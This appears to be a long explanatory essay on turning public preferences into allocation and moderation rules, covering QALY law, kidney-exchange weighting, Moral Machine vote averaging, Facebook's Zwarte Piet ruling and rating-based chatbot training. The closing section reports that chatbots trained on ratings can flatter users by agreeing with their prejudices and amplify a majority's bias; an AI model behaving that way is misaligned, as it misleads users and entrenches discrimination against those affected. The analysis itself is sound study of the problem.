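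Federal law restricts QALYs but does not ban them. AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, quotes a provision of the Affordable Care Act that stops the health secretary from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts life because of disability, as a threshold for what is covered by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Medicare may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable when it negotiates drug prices.

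A broader rule followed in 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule covers recipients of HHS funding, including state Medicaid programmes. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars them from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people an equal opportunity to receive services.

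The rule appears to prohibit the discount on the second treatment in the table, though a court might have to decide whether it protects people who become disabled only because they were saved. It does not expressly prevent a state from using public ratings to value the third treatment, which improves life without extending it. Families USA (2024), a health care advocacy group, asked HHS to confirm that it would allow "equal value of life years gained", a measure that counts each added year of life the same for everyone. The drug in the example would then score 10 for both patients.

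The equal-value measure has its own drawback, because it gives a drug the same credit for ten added years whether it leaves patients healthy or in constant pain. The disability rights organisation DREDF argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that using QALYs is unlawful even alongside this measure. The National Council on Disability has described several other alternatives, some of which avoid QALYs entirely.

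Economists also dispute whether QALYs disadvantage disabled people overall. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced research that found no evidence that QALYs inherently do so. This is compatible with the arithmetic above. Extending a disabled person's life counts for fewer QALYs, but improving it can count for more, because someone in poorer health has more to gain. The overall effect would depend on which treatments disabled people need.

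In September 2026 a federal court in Texas approved a settlement between the government and several states that removed the 2024 rule's provisions on disabled people's right to live in the community. According to DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government’s Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026), the order left the rest of the rule untouched, so the ban on discounting life extension remained in force. That autumn HHS also removed Section 504 protections from people with gender dysphoria (DREDF, 2026), so the department is willing to narrow its disability rules in other areas.

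## Kidney allocation: learning public priorities and removing features

Oregon's list ranked treatments, but in 2016 and 2017 researchers in the United States used public choices to rank patients for a simulated kidney exchange. Their algorithm arranged as many transplants as possible in each round and used the public's priorities only to break ties. Even so, the patients people favoured most were matched nearly twice as often as those they favoured least.

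### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors. Suppose Ann has blood type A and her husband has type B, while Bob has type B and his sister has type A. Ann's husband can give a kidney to Bob, and Bob's sister can give one to Ann. Swaps can also involve three or four pairs. Surgeons perform all the transplants in a swap at the same time, so no donor can back out after their friend or relative has received a kidney.

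With many pairs, finding the best set of swaps is too hard by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. These often find several solutions with the same number of transplants. If Carl also has type B blood and a type A donor, Ann's husband can give his kidney to either Bob or Carl, and two people receive a transplant either way. In the American exchange, a committee sets weights for these choices, based on factors such as whether the patient has previously donated an organ.

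### Public choices as a tie-breaker

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and four colleagues tried learning the weights from the public instead. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person named four patient features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to.

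| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour | 53 | 5 |
| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three and dropped the rest. They also left out race, which they report most participants did not find acceptable. Age probably ranked first partly because the instructions gave it as an example. The low numbers further down are harder to interpret because people could list only what came to mind. As the researchers acknowledge, 30 of the 100 might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly. The features dropped because few people listed them may therefore not be the ones most people reject.

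Another 289 people then had to choose which of two imaginary patients would get the only available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These traits give eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28.

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, an equivalent form of the formula that links raters' choices to scores when developers train language models:

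P(i chosen over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

where wᵢ is the weight of patient type i. Only the ratios between weights matter, so they set the highest weight to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
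| 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

According to the model, about 93 per cent of choices between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, both healthy light drinkers, would favour the younger patient (1 ÷ 1.070 = 0.93). Age also counted for slightly more than drinking, since a healthy heavy drinker aged 30 would be chosen over a healthy light drinker aged 70 about 60 per cent of the time.

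These weights predict choices and do not measure the value of a life. A weight of 0.070 doesn't mean that people would let 14 older patients die to save one younger patient, and survey respondents never compared one patient with several. The algorithm therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

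The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The exchange matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the weights. Each type of patient had about the same chance of a match until the weights were added, which made young, healthy light drinkers much more likely to be matched and old heavy drinkers with cancer much less likely. Nearly all the difference was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB, and a tie-break could decide whether these patients got a kidney at all.

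The researchers did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors and surgeons to help set the weights, and thought the decision-makers should have expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

### Age and drinking as grounds for priority

People's reasons for this ranking partly determine whether it is prejudiced. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes interviews with 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Almost all brought up age without prompting. They argued that younger patients would benefit for longer, or that older patients were more likely to suffer complications. Five had reservations about using age, and two of these suggested giving lower priority only to patients who were much older than the others.

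If age matters only because it predicts how long a transplant will help, an exchange could use the expected benefit instead. The survey behind the weights cannot show whether people would accept this, because it gave the patients' ages but not the years each would gain. A better survey would tell respondents that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would each gain ten years. Anyone who still chose the younger patient would be counting age for its own sake, perhaps out of prejudice or perhaps because they believe the older patient has already had a fair share of life.

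The interviewees considered a patient's habits both to judge whether the patient would take care of the new kidney and to hold patients responsible for behaviour that might have caused their illness. The weights come from questions about drinking before diagnosis, because patients who drink afterwards lose their place on the waiting list. This weakens the first reason, although past drinking might still predict a relapse.

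Blame is a more doubtful reason to give a patient lower priority. Five drinks a day may be a sign of alcoholism, which the US health department treated as a disability when it objected to Oregon's rules on liver transplants. By that standard, an exchange would need medical evidence that former heavy drinkers do worse after a transplant, which a survey showing that people would rather help someone else does not provide. Age is easier to justify as a criterion, but only to the extent that it predicts benefit.

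### Averaging 1.3 million voters

The kidney researchers pooled everyone's answers before estimating weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) instead modelled each voter separately and then combined the models. It used choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website.

Their system describes each possible outcome of a crash with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes are involved. A voter's preferences form a vector, which here is a list of 23 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the outcome's score for that voter:

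score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃

The system estimates the weights that best explain each voter's choices, then takes a simple average across all voters. A car would use the average weights to score the available outcomes and choose the highest. The system averages in advance because a car in an emergency would not have time to run 1.3 million models.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the shortcut by comparing its choices with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. This tests fidelity to the voters, so a system that copied their prejudices perfectly would pass. The individual models were also rough. Voters had made about 14 choices each, and in a simulation with only 10 features, even 30 choices per voter gave an accuracy of 84 per cent.

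The team itself questioned whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. It suggested adding legal or ethical principles over time and using the averaged vote where these did not settle a case. Germany's ban on personal features would be awkward to add this way. Because the ban doesn't choose an outcome, the car would fall back on a vote still influenced by the banned features, unless a designer removed them.

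### Why a minority wins less than its share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that under averaging of preference vectors, a group with 30 per cent of the votes gets its way in less than 30 per cent of disputes. They assume that there are two groups and that everyone within a group has the same preferences. They also assume that each group reports its vector directly and that all vectors have the same length. The difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, so no kind of dispute is more common than another.

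For example, suppose a kidney programme considers only how young patients are and how long they have waited, measured on comparable scales. A 70 per cent majority cares only about youth, so its vector is (1, 0). The other 30 per cent cares only about waiting time, so its vector is (0, 1). The average is (0.7, 0.3).

The groups disagree whenever the older patient has waited longer. The averaged rule picks the minority's choice only if the older patient's advantage in waiting time is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 ÷ 0.3) the younger patient's advantage in age, which happens in about 26 per cent of disagreements.

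More generally, let a be the minority's share of the population and t the angle between the two vectors, which is 90 degrees in this example. The average then lies at an angle f from the majority's vector, where

tan f = a sin t / (1 − a + a cos t)

The two groups disagree in t/180 of all cases, and the averaged rule goes against the majority in f/180 of all cases. The minority therefore gets its way in f/t of the disagreements. The table shows the results for a minority of 30 per cent.

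| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

At 150 degrees the minority's vector is about (−0.87, 0.5), so the minority mainly wants to favour older patients. The average is then (0.44, 0.15). The minority has reduced the weight on youth but not reversed it, and its concern for waiting time counts for little. Averaging is therefore close to proportional when the groups nearly agree, but becomes less so as they disagree more.

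The exact percentages depend on the assumptions. Noothigattu and colleagues did not adjust their voters' vectors to the same length, so voters whose choices follow a rule more consistently have longer vectors. A minority could therefore do better than the table suggests if its views are very consistent, or worse if they are less so. Members of real groups also disagree with each other, although Feffer and colleagues maintain that the problem would remain.

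The minority does worse if people misreport their preferences. In the 90-degree example, the majority could report (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to penalise patients for having waited. The average would then be about (0.63, 0). Waiting time would have no weight, so the majority would win every dispute. The minority could not improve this result by changing its own report.

Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority always gets everything it wants if the reports reach an equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report. For a minority of 30 per cent, an equilibrium exists whenever the angle is below about 155 degrees. They argue informally that members of a group need not conspire, as long as they know the size of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to calculate in this way, but organised groups might if a health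 service consulted them about a real allocation policy.

Other ways of combining vectors also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but in this two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Applying the preferences of one person chosen at random would give the minority a 30 per cent chance of deciding, but it would ignore everyone else's preferences, which seems wrong for such important decisions.

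Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tested a similar use of chance. Her algorithm estimates how preferences vary across the population and draws a new set of weights each time a pair joins the exchange, so unpopular types of patient sometimes get priority. In her simulations, the average match ranked 3.24 in the preferences drawn, where 1 is best and 8 is worst, compared with 3.66 for the single set of weights and 4.06 for no weights. However, the comparison favoured her method, because the method chose matches using the same drawn preferences that she used to rank them.

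### Four technical corrections

A fairer way of combining votes helps when the majority is prejudiced and a minority is not, but it cannot remove a prejudice that nearly everyone shares. Drawing a voter at random would sometimes apply a bigot's preferences. A designer who wants to exclude a preference has to intervene more directly.

Removing a feature sometimes overrides few people's preferences. Almost all the interviewees in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. But other features can still act as proxies for the removed one, as they do in insurance. Suppose that a hospital committee always chose the younger patient, and that younger patients usually had children at home. A model trained on the committee's decisions without the patients' ages would learn to favour parents, even though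 the committee never cared about parenthood. Survey participants can also infer features that a description omits. For example, they could infer that a patient who would gain forty years of life from a transplant is probably not elderly.

The designer can avoid the mistake about parents by including age when training the model and setting its weight to zero afterwards. During training, the model can attribute the committee's choices to age and give no weight to parenthood, so neither feature has any influence once the age weight is removed. If people really do value parenthood, older patients will still be at a disadvantage because fewer of them have children at home.

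The weight must also be exactly zero. In the kidney exchange study, replacing the weights with nearly equal ones, from 0.993 to 1 in the same order, hardly changed the matches. When an algorithm uses weights to break ties, even a tiny preference for younger patients decides every choice between patients who are otherwise identical.

An exchange could instead constrain outcomes by requiring that older and younger patients receive kidneys at the same rate. This would limit the effect of age whether it came from an explicit weight or a proxy. But a gap between the rates might have a medical cause, such as blood type, and closing it could then mean fewer transplants. Equal averages can also hide a disadvantaged subgroup. If 80 per cent of older light drinkers and 44 per cent of older heavy drinkers received kidneys, and the two groups were the same size, the rate for older patients would be 62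 per cent. If the rate for younger patients were also 62 per cent, the exchange would meet the requirement despite the much lower rate for older heavy drinkers.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proposes asking people about outcomes from the start. It argues that asking them to compare individual patients confuses the means of allocation with its ends. Under its proposal, people would state their long-run goals for the system, and optimisation would find the policy that best achieves them. Nobody would have to choose between an old patient and a young one. But if people chose to maximise the years of life gained, the best policy might still favour the young, even though nobody had endorsed age as a criterion.

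Giving groups a veto would protect minorities whose preferences have little effect on an average. For instance, representatives of older patients could reject any weight on age. The programme would need a default rule for when a group used its veto, and whoever chose that rule would have much of the power. A group could also block a rule that was fair but inconvenient for its members. A veto wouldn't help against a prejudice that its targets share. Older visitors to the Moral Machine also favoured the young, so representatives of older patients might not object to a rule that did the same.

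### What simple models miss

A designer can set the weight on age to zero only if people's use of age can be reduced to a single weight. The interviews suggest that many people do not reason this way. Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds to a feature or otherwise did not treat it as a steady scale.

One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two. A linear model cannot represent this because it gives each additional child the same value. Several participants considered waiting time only when it approached the five to ten years that people typically survive on dialysis. Others ignored small differences between patients, or gave a feature more importance when the patients were otherwise similar.

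Features also interacted. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. If a designer removed the separate weight on age from a model of these participants' preferences, age would still influence the model through the preference about dependents.

Twenty interviews are enough to show that a linear model would misrepresent some people, but not how common each pattern is. Many participants said that adding up weighted features best described their own method, yet they could not give precise weights. More flexible models, such as neural networks, could capture thresholds and interactions, but they would be harder to correct because they have no single weight on age that a designer could inspect or remove.

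### Answers that change over time

Even a perfect model of someone's answers might be out of date within days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose between imaginary kidney patients in up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The patients differed in eight features, including expected years of life gained, past drinking, obesity and violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

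When people saw the same comparison again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers least often when almost every feature favoured the same patient. These rates may be underestimates because the sample excludes people who dropped out early or did not pay attention.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both changed a lot than for people who were stable in both.

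Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in individual answers to cancel out across many voters. This should work for random slips, but not if people drift in the same direction. Keswani and colleagues found that the more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. If tired people fall back on an obvious feature such as age, the average will exaggerate its importance, however many answers it includes.

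If a designer treats stable preferences as the ones people endorse and discards the rest, the system could keep consistent prejudices and lose the views of people who keep changing their minds about a hard case, who may be taking it more seriously. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why people changed their minds, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Reasons could also help designers correct for prejudice, because someone who thinks an older patient would benefit less from a kidney will often make the same choice as someone who thinks old people matter less.

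## Content rules: Facebook and blackface in the Netherlands

In August 2020 Facebook banned images of blackface, including pictures of Zwarte Piet ("Black Pete"), a character in the Dutch festival of Saint Nicholas. A poll of 29,000 people that November found that 55 per cent wanted Zwarte Piet to keep his traditional appearance and almost seven in ten disagreed with the ban, according to DutchNews.nl's *Support for blackface Piet continues to shrink, but Facebook ban is controversial* (2020). The Dutch pollsters asked people directly about the disputed practice, whereas Oregon's interviewers never asked residents about the rule that the state built on their answers.

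In November Sinterklaas, a bishop, arrives in Dutch towns with his helpers, called Piets, and on 5 December families exchange presents. White people traditionally played the Piets in black face paint, Afro wigs, red lips and gold earrings. Defenders see an innocent children's tradition, while critics see a caricature of a black servant that goes back to slavery. Most towns now use "sooty Piets", who have only smudges on their faces, as if they had climbed down a chimney.

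### Dutch opinion from 2013 to 2026

The November 2020 poll came from EenVandaag, a current affairs programme that regularly polls people on whether Zwarte Piet's appearance should change. DutchNews.nl's *Support for traditional Piet declines, Dutch paper calls for a truce* (2017) gives earlier EenVandaag results, and Klapwijk's *Onderzoek Sinterklaas 2021* (2021) gives later ones. Driessen and van der Schelde's *Nederland over (Zwarte) Piet* (2022) describes a poll in which the research firm I&O offered people a longer list of options. In a third series of polls, people choose between a fully black Piet and a sooty one. Hart van Nederland's *Kanteling in pietendebat* (2026) reports the latest results from that series.

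The table shows the percentage of respondents who gave each answer. The first column of figures is from EenVandaag, the next two are from I&O, and the last is from Hart van Nederland.

| Year | Do not change him | Keep him black | Keep him black, or have a mix | Prefer black to sooty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 89 | | | |
| 2016 | 74 | 65 | 79 | |
| 2017 | 68 | | | |
| 2018 | | 50 | 69 | |
| 2019 | 71 | | | |
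| 2020 | 55 | 39 | 60 | |
| 2021 | 56 | 38 | 59 | |
| 2022 | | 33 | 58 | |
| 2023 | | | | 62 |
| 2025 | | | | 64 |
| 2026 | | | | 72 |

In 2020 EenVandaag's poll found majority support for the traditional Piet, but I&O's did not. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. I&O let people choose a mix of black, sooty and coloured Piets, and counted this as wanting his appearance to change. But people who chose the mix still accepted some Piets in blackface, and together with those who wanted him to stay black, they made up a majority in every I&O poll.

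Hart van Nederland's question can make opinion look more divided than it is. In 2026, 72 per cent preferred the fully black Piet, but 64 per cent found the sooty one acceptable, so many people who prefer blackface would evidently accept the sooty version too.

The people whom the character is said to demean held very different opinions. Klapwijk's survey included 525 people of Surinamese or Antillean descent, many of whose families come from former Dutch slave colonies. Of these, 75 per cent wanted Piet's appearance to change, compared with 32 per cent of all participants, and 67 per cent considered him racist, compared with 17 per cent. More than half of this group had personally experienced discriminatory behaviour involving Zwarte Piet.

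I&O also asked whether dark-skinned Dutch people feeling discriminated against would be a sufficient reason to change Piet's appearance. In 2022, 36 per cent agreed and 44 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed kept their preference after hearing the main objection to it, so their answers are stronger evidence of endorsement than a choice between two pictures.

### The rule and the removed video

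Facebook added "caricatures of Black people in the form of blackface" to the content it prohibits as hate speech. A company spokesperson told Euronews (2020) that Facebook might remove images of Piet in blackface when users reported them, but would leave up images of Piets without it. Users could still post blackface to condemn it or raise awareness of it, but no other intention exempted a post.

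Almost 70 per cent of EenVandaag's panel disagreed with Facebook's ban, while 55 per cent wanted Piet left alone, so more than a tenth of the panel must have opposed the ban without insisting on a black Piet. They may have objected to a company making the decision, or to removing pictures of something that was still legal.

In December 2020 a Dutch user posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two Zwarte Piets, with the caption "happy child!" One of the Piets gave the child a hat and said it made him look like a real Piet. Fewer than 1,000 people viewed the video, and nobody shared it. Another user reported it, and Facebook removed it the next day. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Facebook created to review its decisions, and argued that "the color does not matter" because Piet is important to children.

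### What the Oversight Board disagreed about

The Oversight Board's *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*, published in April 2021, upheld the removal. The members agreed that protecting people from discrimination was a legitimate aim, but that sparing them offence was not. They also thought that international human rights law would not let a government prohibit this video, but that a company could go further if it explained why in advance. They disagreed about whether Facebook had enough evidence of harm.

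The majority relied partly on the Dutch Ombudsman for Children, who had found that portrayals of Zwarte Piet can contribute to bullying and exclusion. Other reports described Black children who felt unsafe at home during the festival and were afraid to go to school. A United Nations committee had linked the character to structural racism and said that even a deeply rooted tradition does not justify discriminatory stereotypes.

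None of this evidence concerned the video itself. The majority connected the two by arguing that many such posts would together create a degrading environment for Black people, even if each did little harm. Repeated exposure could damage children's self-esteem and make other people more tolerant of violence. Labels or warning screens would leave the images in place, and moderators could not reliably judge the intentions behind so many posts. The majority also took into account that the family could still share a celebration with a sooty Piet.

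The minority thought the rule was too broad and saw no clear causal link between this video and the harm. The child had been encouraged to identify with Piet, which could be seen as positive. The minority worried that a rule based on cumulative harm would be hard to distinguish from one that protects people from offence. It also wanted more information about whom Facebook had consulted in the Netherlands. Facebook had spoken to more than 60 experts and groups, but the minority could not tell how many of them knew the festival.

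The majority had good evidence that Zwarte Piet harms some children, but most of it concerned the festival rather than pictures on Facebook. The argument that harm accumulates depends on how often Black users would see such pictures, and the decision gives no figure. Facebook also relied on reports, so it probably left up many posts that only Piet's supporters saw. But the minority's standard would be almost impossible to meet, because if harm does build up from many posts, nobody could trace it to any one of them.

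All the members thought Facebook had explained the removal badly. It had told the user that the post was hate speech without mentioning the rule on blackface. The Board recommended naming the rule in such notices and giving the reasons for it. According to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Depiction of Zwarte Piet* (2021), the company acted on one of the recommendations that June by expanding the explanation in its hate speech policy.

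### Whether the ban changed opinion

Support for the traditional Piet fell by 16 percentage points between EenVandaag's polls of November 2019 and November 2020. Facebook announced its ban between the two polls, but the timing is weak evidence that the ban caused the fall, because support had already dropped by 18 points between 2013 and 2019.

Campaigners had spent years protesting at parades. In 2017 Piet's supporters blocked a motorway to stop demonstrators from reaching the town of Dokkum, and three-quarters of EenVandaag's panel said they could understand why. Campaigners had also gone to court. In 2014 an Amsterdam court told the mayor to reconsider a parade permit because of Zwarte Piet, but the Council of State overturned the decision, ruling that a mayor could consider only public order and safety. The changes to parades therefore came mainly from organisers, broadcasters and local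 authorities. Since 2019 the national arrival and the children's programme *Sinterklaasjournaal* have used only sooty Piets.

In 2020, Black Lives Matter protests also spread to the Netherlands, and some online shops stopped selling blackface products. According to DutchNews.nl's *Sooty Piets take over, blackface out of favour in most towns* (2021), Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who had once played Piet, said that year that his position had undergone "major changes". Google announced a ban the same year on advertisements with any kind of Piet, even a sooty one.

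Klapwijk attributes the shift in opinion to the attention that the protests received and does not mention Facebook. This explanation is plausible, but polls taken a year apart cannot separate the effect of the protests from that of Facebook's ban. The ban also started across the whole country at once, so there was no group of Dutch users without it for comparison.

Later polls give little reason to think the rule has a lasting effect on opinion. EenVandaag's figure barely moved in 2021, and Hart van Nederland's rose by ten points between 2023 and 2026, with the rule still in force. Hart van Nederland's *Zwarte Piet nauwelijks meer te zien, maar naam blijft populair onder Nederlanders* (2026) reports another 2026 poll, in which only 36 per cent supported the changes to Piet's appearance. These figures can't show whether support for the traditional Piet would have recovered even more without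 Facebook's rule.

People have become more willing to accept the alternative. In 2019, 31 per cent of EenVandaag's participants accepted the decision to use only sooty Piets at the national arrival and on *Sinterklaasjournaal*. That share had risen to 46 per cent by 2021. One participant was not enthusiastic about sooty Piets but would put up with them if they ended the argument. This is acceptance of a new practice rather than a change of moral view.

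The use of blackface has changed more than people's preference for it. Vrij Nederland's *Zwarte Piet vecht zich terug met hulp van extreemrechts* (2026) reports that blackface has almost disappeared from official arrivals. But on 14 November 2026, about 30 black Piets held their own parade near the national arrival in Grave. The magazine found prominent far-right figures, some with convictions, among the black Piets who now turn up alongside official events.

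Jerry Afriyie, a former leader of the campaign group Kick Out Zwarte Piet, considers the change irreversible. He told a Dutch newspaper that what matters is whether the majority will take account of people who experience discrimination, not how many people have fond memories of Piet. Facebook also justified its rule by the harm it would prevent, so the rule could succeed without changing anyone's mind.

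There is little evidence that this harm has declined. In 2021, Klapwijk asked participants of Surinamese or Antillean descent how the debate about racism had affected the discriminatory behaviour they experienced around Zwarte Piet. Thirty-six per cent said it had increased, and 13 per cent said it had decreased. They were describing the effects of the whole public debate, of which Facebook's rule was a small part.

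### Facebook's user votes

The minority on the Oversight Board feared that Facebook's power might "distort or even supplant" the democratic processes that would counter discrimination. Facebook had once tried to share some of this power by letting users vote on changes to its terms of service and data policies. A vote bound the company only if more than 30 per cent of users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
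|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | About 75% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | Under 0.04% | 87% for the old terms | Adopted the new ones |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Under 0.07% | 88% for the old terms | Adopted the new ones |

Facebook's 2009 vote on its new terms needed about 60 million votes to be valid. Turnout fell short, but Facebook waived the threshold and treated the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that the company also promised to lower the threshold, and that researchers had called the vote "democracy theatre".

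The threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012, and this time Facebook applied it. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's explanation that the June result was only advisory. In December, one of the proposals was to end voting. Facebook had more than a billion users by then, so a binding result would have required over 300 million votes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice-president, announced that the company would adopt the changes despite the result, and argued that users' written comments had been more useful than the vote. *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reports that the company had already complained that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality.

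Facebook was right that so few voters could not represent a billion users. The voters were self-selected, and a privacy group had campaigned for a "no" vote in December. But turnout had also been tiny in 2009, when Facebook accepted a result it liked. If the company had wanted to know what most users thought, it could have surveyed a random sample.

Even a well-run vote would not have settled the dispute about Zwarte Piet. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, so a worldwide vote would have depended almost entirely on people with no connection to the festival. In a national vote, the majority could have outvoted the Surinamese and Antillean Dutch.

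### The rule since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened its rules and renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters had made too many mistakes. In remarks quoted by The Blaze, he said that wrongly removing even 1 per cent of posts would affect millions of people. He also argued that some rules on immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream discourse.

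Mistakes by filters are a reason to improve the filters or remove fewer doubtful posts, but they do not show that a rule forbids the wrong things. The appeal to mainstream discourse is a different kind of reason, closer to an argument from popular preference. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept (2025) that the new rules were no more neutral than the old ones, because deciding what to remove had always been political.

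Meta publishes earlier versions of its policy, so anyone can compare them, as they can with the published rules for some chatbots. The *Hateful Conduct* policy now allows users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It no longer lists comparing women to household objects or property among its examples of banned content. But in late November 2026 it still listed blackface as a harmful stereotype in its more severe category, alongside Holocaust denial.

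Meta's stated reasons for the blackface rule have narrowed. Meta has deleted the old policy's statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The current text justifies banning harmful stereotypes by their history and their frequent links to offline violence. This justification still fits blackface, but it gives less support to the argument that persuaded the Oversight Board's majority about the environment that many harmless-looking posts would create on Facebook.

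In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and called on it to assess their effects on human rights. The Board has continued to rule against Meta under the new policy. In a later case about emojis, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts and recommended that Meta audit the training data for the automated systems that enforce the policy.

Training data could matter for Zwarte Piet too. New Lines Magazine describes performers who put a token smudge of soot over solid dark make-up, or paint their faces blue or green but keep the Afro wig. A system trained on clear examples of black and sooty Piets might not be able to classify these performers as either.

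## Language models: ratings from the public and rules from the developer

Facebook's rule on blackface applied to pictures that its users had posted. A chatbot's developer bears more responsibility, because the chatbot produces the content itself. Developers shape its answers partly with ratings from ordinary people and partly with written principles. The model can learn a popular prejudice from the ratings, and the principles are one of the main ways to prevent this.

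### How ratings become a chatbot's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the result as a document generator that reflects the biases of its sources. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it to write answers that score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer.

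Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise training can favour strange text that happens to score well. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score ÷ λ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose an employer asks whether to interview Anna or Peter, who are equally qualified. The original model names each of them half the time, but 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that names Peter. With β set to 1 in the formula that links raters' choices to scores, that answer scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, more than the one that names Anna. The penalty determines how far training then shifts the model towards naming Peter.

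| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Answers that name Peter after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, the chatbot almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters prefer. An engineer who lowers λ to get more useful answers may not realize that this also affects hiring advice. Ratings can also add to a bias already in the training documents. If the original model had named Peter 60 per cent of the time, a penalty of 0.5 would raise his share to 77 per cent.

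The raters may not have meant to favour men. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether the choice reflects personal taste or a view of the public good. Some raters may have liked the paragraph about Peter because it was more confident. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but combined their judgments into a single score. A slightly prejudiced answer can win such a comparison by being more helpful in other ways.

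Most raters may hold different views from most of the public. Companies have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and students, mostly from rich Western countries, and they give raters instructions. A prejudice that is common among the public could therefore be rare among raters, or the reverse.

Ratings can also teach a chatbot to agree with its users' prejudices. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, note that people reward agreement more consistently than correction. A chatbot trained on such ratings may agree with both a sexist employer and his egalitarian colleague. It can therefore repeat a prejudice even if most people don't share it.

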